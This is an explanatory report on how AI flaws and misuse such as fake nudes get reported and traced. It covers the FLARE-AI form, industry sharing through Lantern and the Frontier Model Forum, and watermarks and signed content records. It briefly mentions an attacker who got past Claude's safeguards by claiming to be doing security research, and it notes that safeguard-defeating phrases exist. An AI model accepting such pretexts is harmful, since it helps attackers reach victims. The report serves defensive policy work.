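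Testers need protection from bans because testing whether an image model will undress people in pictures leaves much the same prompts in the logs as using it to undress a colleague. But a promise to protect anyone who claims to be a researcher would be easy to abuse. The attacker who broke into Mexican government networks, for example, told Claude that the work was security research. A provider would do better to base protection on something it can check, such as whether the tester used only pictures of invented people.

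The most ambitious part of the plan is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive each report and pass it to everyone who might need to act, including developers, the companies that host models, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after the companies had time to fix it. In April 2025 the researchers were discussing a pilot with possible partners.

### FLARE-AI

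Some of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, an open-source web form for reporting AI flaws and incidents, on 1 July 2026. To design it, they compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases, and found three basic faults (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*).

Existing reporting channels are hard to find. Many of the AI researchers interviewed did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had any, and developers often keep two or three email addresses for different kinds of report.

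Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. Reports also lack a common format. The forms range from seven fields, on OpenAI's form for security flaws, to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, which records attacks on AI systems, and each organisation classifies harms in its own way.

As a result, the reporter has to send the report to each organisation separately. Filling in the forms to inform a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

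Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's content form, which the woman reporting the fake nude would use, did not. It was also one of four systems for which the researchers recorded no process for sharing reports with other affected organisations.

#### The form and where reports go

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material, because possessing or sending it can be a crime. The answers to the other two questions determine which questions come next.

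Six fields are required, and reporters can fill in up to 30. The fields cover the AI system, what happened, the kind of harm and who suffered it, the steps to reproduce the problem, and the policy it may violate. Reporters can attach files and describe each one, and give a session identifier that helps the company find the conversation in its logs. They can also give their country, which developers wanted partly because of their duties under the Digital Services Act.

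The reporter can download the finished report without FLARE-AI keeping a copy, or choose recipients from a list. Based on the reporter's answers, software suggests the developer if the report names a particular model, also suggests a coordination body such as CERT at Carnegie Mellon University if it describes a security weakness, and suggests a public incident database if an incident has already caused harm. The file follows a standard format that the recipients' software can read.

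At launch, much of this was still a demonstration. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the rest, reporters got a list of suitable recipients and a report file, and had to send the file themselves.

#### How the researchers tested it

Between June and August 2025, the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the child-protection group Thorn. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. Their comments led to clearer wording and an "unknown" option for people who could not identify the model.

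These sessions showed where experienced testers got stuck, but not whether FLARE-AI brings in more reports or gets flaws fixed sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research. Neither the paper nor the launch announcement gives the number of reports filed. A fair test could randomly assign researchers to report a known flaw through FLARE-AI or through the companies' own forms, then compare how many finish a report and how many developers fix the flaw.

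### Which parts suit reports about people

FLARE-AI accepts reports of incidents as well as flaws, so the woman could use it to describe her picture. Some parts of its form would help her more than most companies' forms do, but others would be useless or harmful.

| Part of FLARE-AI | For a flaw report | For a misuse report |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" option for the model | Experts seldom need it | Most victims need it |
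| Session identifier | Leads staff to the conversation | Helps only if the reporter has seen a shared chat |
| Evidence files | Show what the model produced | Useful, but may include an intimate picture |
| Steps to reproduce | Let staff confirm the flaw | Do not show who misused the model |
| Delivery to many developers | Lets each one test its own model | Spreads the picture and the accusation |
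| Copy to a public database | Warns other people | May expose the victim or an innocent suspect |

The two reports differ most in where they should be sent. A researcher who finds a phrase that defeats several models' safeguards wants a dozen companies to know about it. The woman also has a reason to contact a dozen companies if she doesn't know which model the man used. But staff at all of them might then see the picture, and at most one or two of the companies could find his account.

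To protect privacy, FLARE-AI is designed to scan written answers for personal information and to give developers more detail than public databases. But scanning the text would not catch a recognisable face in an attached picture. Child-safety experts suggested a better approach for abuse material, in which the evidence goes only to the proper authority and FLARE-AI receives a separate report without it. A system for fake nudes of adults could do something similar by sending each provider a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the picture. Only a provider that found a match would need to see the picture.

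A system for reporting misuse would also need features that a system for reporting flaws can omit. Unlike a model, a user can be harmed by a false report, for example by losing their account, so accused users need a way to respond. Reporters need to be able to hide their names from the people they report. Filtering out false reports also matters more when each report goes to ten companies, since a single false one could take up an hour of staff time at each.

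### When a banned user moves to another model

A flaw can affect many AI companies because their models have similar weaknesses, and a person banned by one company can open an account with another. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) argues that AI companies therefore need a central reporting system to warn one another. People can also divide a project among several companies' models so that no company sees enough to become suspicious.

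#### The child-abuse model

This proposal is modeled on US law on child sexual abuse material. Companies must report what they find to the clearing house NCMEC, but the law does not require them to look for it. Courts have relied on this distinction when rejecting claims that the reports amount to unconstitutional government searches. A similar law for AI could require companies that discover serious misuse to report it to a central body, which could then warn other developers.

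A company could respond by looking for misuse less, since it has to report only what it knows about. It could also move its models onto users' own devices, where it would not see the conversations. De Mello Barreto raises this danger but does not estimate its size. Experience with child abuse material is somewhat reassuring, because companies send NCMEC millions of reports a year without any general duty to search. But the legal and reputational pressure on them may be weaker for scams or fake nudes of adults.

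Another option is to require AI companies to keep certain records, as American banks must, and let the authorities obtain them through legal process. That would preserve evidence even if a company didn't recognise the misuse at the time. However, the companies would also be storing a lot of private information, since people tell chatbots things that would never appear in bank records. De Mello Barreto suggests limiting any such system to warning signs of catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Other possible safeguards are deleting the data after a fixed period and allowing people to sue over improper access.

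Those limits would exclude the woman's case. A clearinghouse that covered it would have to collect information about behaviour that is much more common, and about many more people.

Other proposals would give outsiders a government office to contact. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI failures, accidents and security breaches, probably run by the US standards agency NIST. Tech Policy Press' *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* proposes a hotline for state attorneys general. Victims might find a hotline more easily than a company's form, but staff would still have to work out which company could identify the user.

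#### What companies already share

The closest working example is Lantern, a programme that lets companies share information about child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, runs Lantern, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently joined it. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 31 members at the end of 2025, including three financial institutions.

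| What members shared through Lantern in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 |
| Hashes of files | 369,230 |
| Keywords and prompts for generative AI | 32,729 |
| Pieces of account information | 6,941 |

Members reported acting against 31,504 accounts that year because of this information. Reporting results is voluntary, so the true number may be higher. The reported number can't be compared directly with the number of items shared, because one web address can lead to many accounts.

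Account information made up only 0.7% of the items, but it can reveal links that no single company could see. In one case, Meta investigated a man who was sharing abuse material and apparently arranging payments. Details that Meta shared led the payments company Block to 18 Cash App accounts with suspected links to buying or selling such material. According to the Tech Coalition, Block would have struggled to recognise the payments without Meta's information.

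In one of two newer arrangements, six large AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under an agreement from March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three subjects for sharing: weaknesses in models, threats to the models themselves, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This list covers ways to bypass a model's safeguards, but not the names of people who make fake nudes. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" but doesn't publish figures that would let outsiders assess them.

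OpenAI and ten other companies have agreed to exchange information about scams through a system built by Google, according to The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord*. The information covers fraudulent web addresses, patterns of impersonation and AI-generated media. Sharing it could help because each victim sees only a small part of a fraud.

#### When one company's mistake spreads

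Sharing can also spread false accusations. If Anthropic had immediately sent all its bans to a clearinghouse and other companies had copied them, people whose bans Anthropic later overturned could have lost several accounts and had to appeal to each company. A clearinghouse limited to serious misuse would have received fewer of these mistaken bans.

Lantern requires members to investigate on their own service and act only if they find a violation there. But BSR, a consultancy that reviewed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that companies without enough resources may share or act on information without reviewing it.

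Waiting to report a banned user until they have appealed would prevent some errors, but the user could turn to another model in the meantime. Identifying the right person is also hard. Matching users by email address will miss anyone who registers a new one, and matching them by payment card may identify a user's spouse instead. The quality of reports to NCMEC shows that a central body doesn't solve these problems by itself. Amazon withdrew over a million of its reports, and OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for common standards to make companies' reports more useful to investigators.

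### Marks that an outsider can read

A central system can warn the right companies only if someone knows which company's model was involved. Three tools could provide this information, each using a different kind of evidence.

An image generator can watermark a picture by slightly changing its pixels in ways that people can't see but a matching detector can find. Google has put a watermark called SynthID in its models' images since 2023, and users of its Gemini app can upload a picture to check for it. Heavy editing, or redrawing the picture with another model, can destroy a watermark, and a skilled forger may be able to add one to a real photograph. A detector for one company's watermark may also miss other companies' watermarks.

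**Signed content records.** A file can carry a record of the tool that made it and any later edits. The company behind the tool signs the record with a secret key, so software can detect whether the record has been altered. Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support a common standard for these records, known as C2PA or Content Credentials. Screenshots lose the record, and many websites remove it when someone uploads a picture. A genuine record can also mislead. Someone could make a trivial change to a real photograph with an AI editor, then use the resulting record to suggest that the whole picture is fake.

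**Agent identifiers.** An AI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf can sign each request. The website can check the signature and include it in a report, and the agent's provider may then be able to find the user from its own records. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since 2025, but a criminal who runs an agent on their own computer can leave the signature out.

Websites are far from relying on such identifiers. In October 2026, for example, US banks were blocking outside AI agents, including those to which customers had given their passwords, while they explored controlled access, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026). An agent that logs in with a customer's password and has no identifier can look just like the customer, so a bank that noticed a fraud might not know there was an AI company to contact.

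Large commercial image services commonly use watermarks, signed records or both in late 2026, but nobody appears to publish the share of AI-made pictures that still carry a readable mark when people see them. The biggest gap is in open-weight models, because a person who runs one on their own computer can usually switch off the software that adds the mark. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) examined ten open-weight video models and found that their developers published very little about safeguards against fake intimate images. The researchers wrote to the developers of all ten models and received one brief reply.

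Software can also estimate whether a picture is AI-made even if it carries no mark. In November 2026, OpenAI released a free tool for vetted organisations that detects child sexual abuse material and indicates whether AI may have made it. The tool helps a charity recognise such material, but not trace it to a particular company's model.

### The same picture with and without a mark

Suppose the woman's former coworker used a commercial image service that signs its files and saves its users' pictures. He posts the original file, and the image board leaves the signed record in place. She opens the file in a free checking tool, which shows the company's name and the time, 9:14 p.m. on 3 March. She then sends the file to the company.

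The signature shows that nobody has altered the picture, so the company can search for an exact copy among the pictures it made in that minute. It finds a single copy, in an account that also contains the portrait the user uploaded and his request to undress the woman in it. The reviewer doesn't have to look at anyone else's pictures.

Now suppose the picture has no watermark, and the board has compressed it and removed the record. The woman can identify the company only by the logo in the corner. If someone pasted the logo there, she writes to the wrong company, whose search finds nothing.

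If the logo is genuine, the company still has a much harder search. Suppose it makes 10 million pictures a day and keeps each for 90 days, which leaves 900 million to search. Compression has changed the file, so the software has to accept near matches. If it wrongly matches one unrelated picture in a million, it will return about 900 wrong pictures along with the right one. A reviewer could dismiss most of them quickly, but would have to look at hundreds of strangers' private pictures to do so. Searching for uploads of the woman's portrait might shorten the list, if she can supply the portrait and the company has kept the uploads.

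A watermark that survived compression would give a result between these two. If it identified only the company, the woman would know where to write, but the staff would still have to search all 900 million pictures. If it also contained a code for the individual picture, they could go straight to the account. The code should mean nothing to anyone outside the company, or strangers could use it to link all the pictures one person had made.
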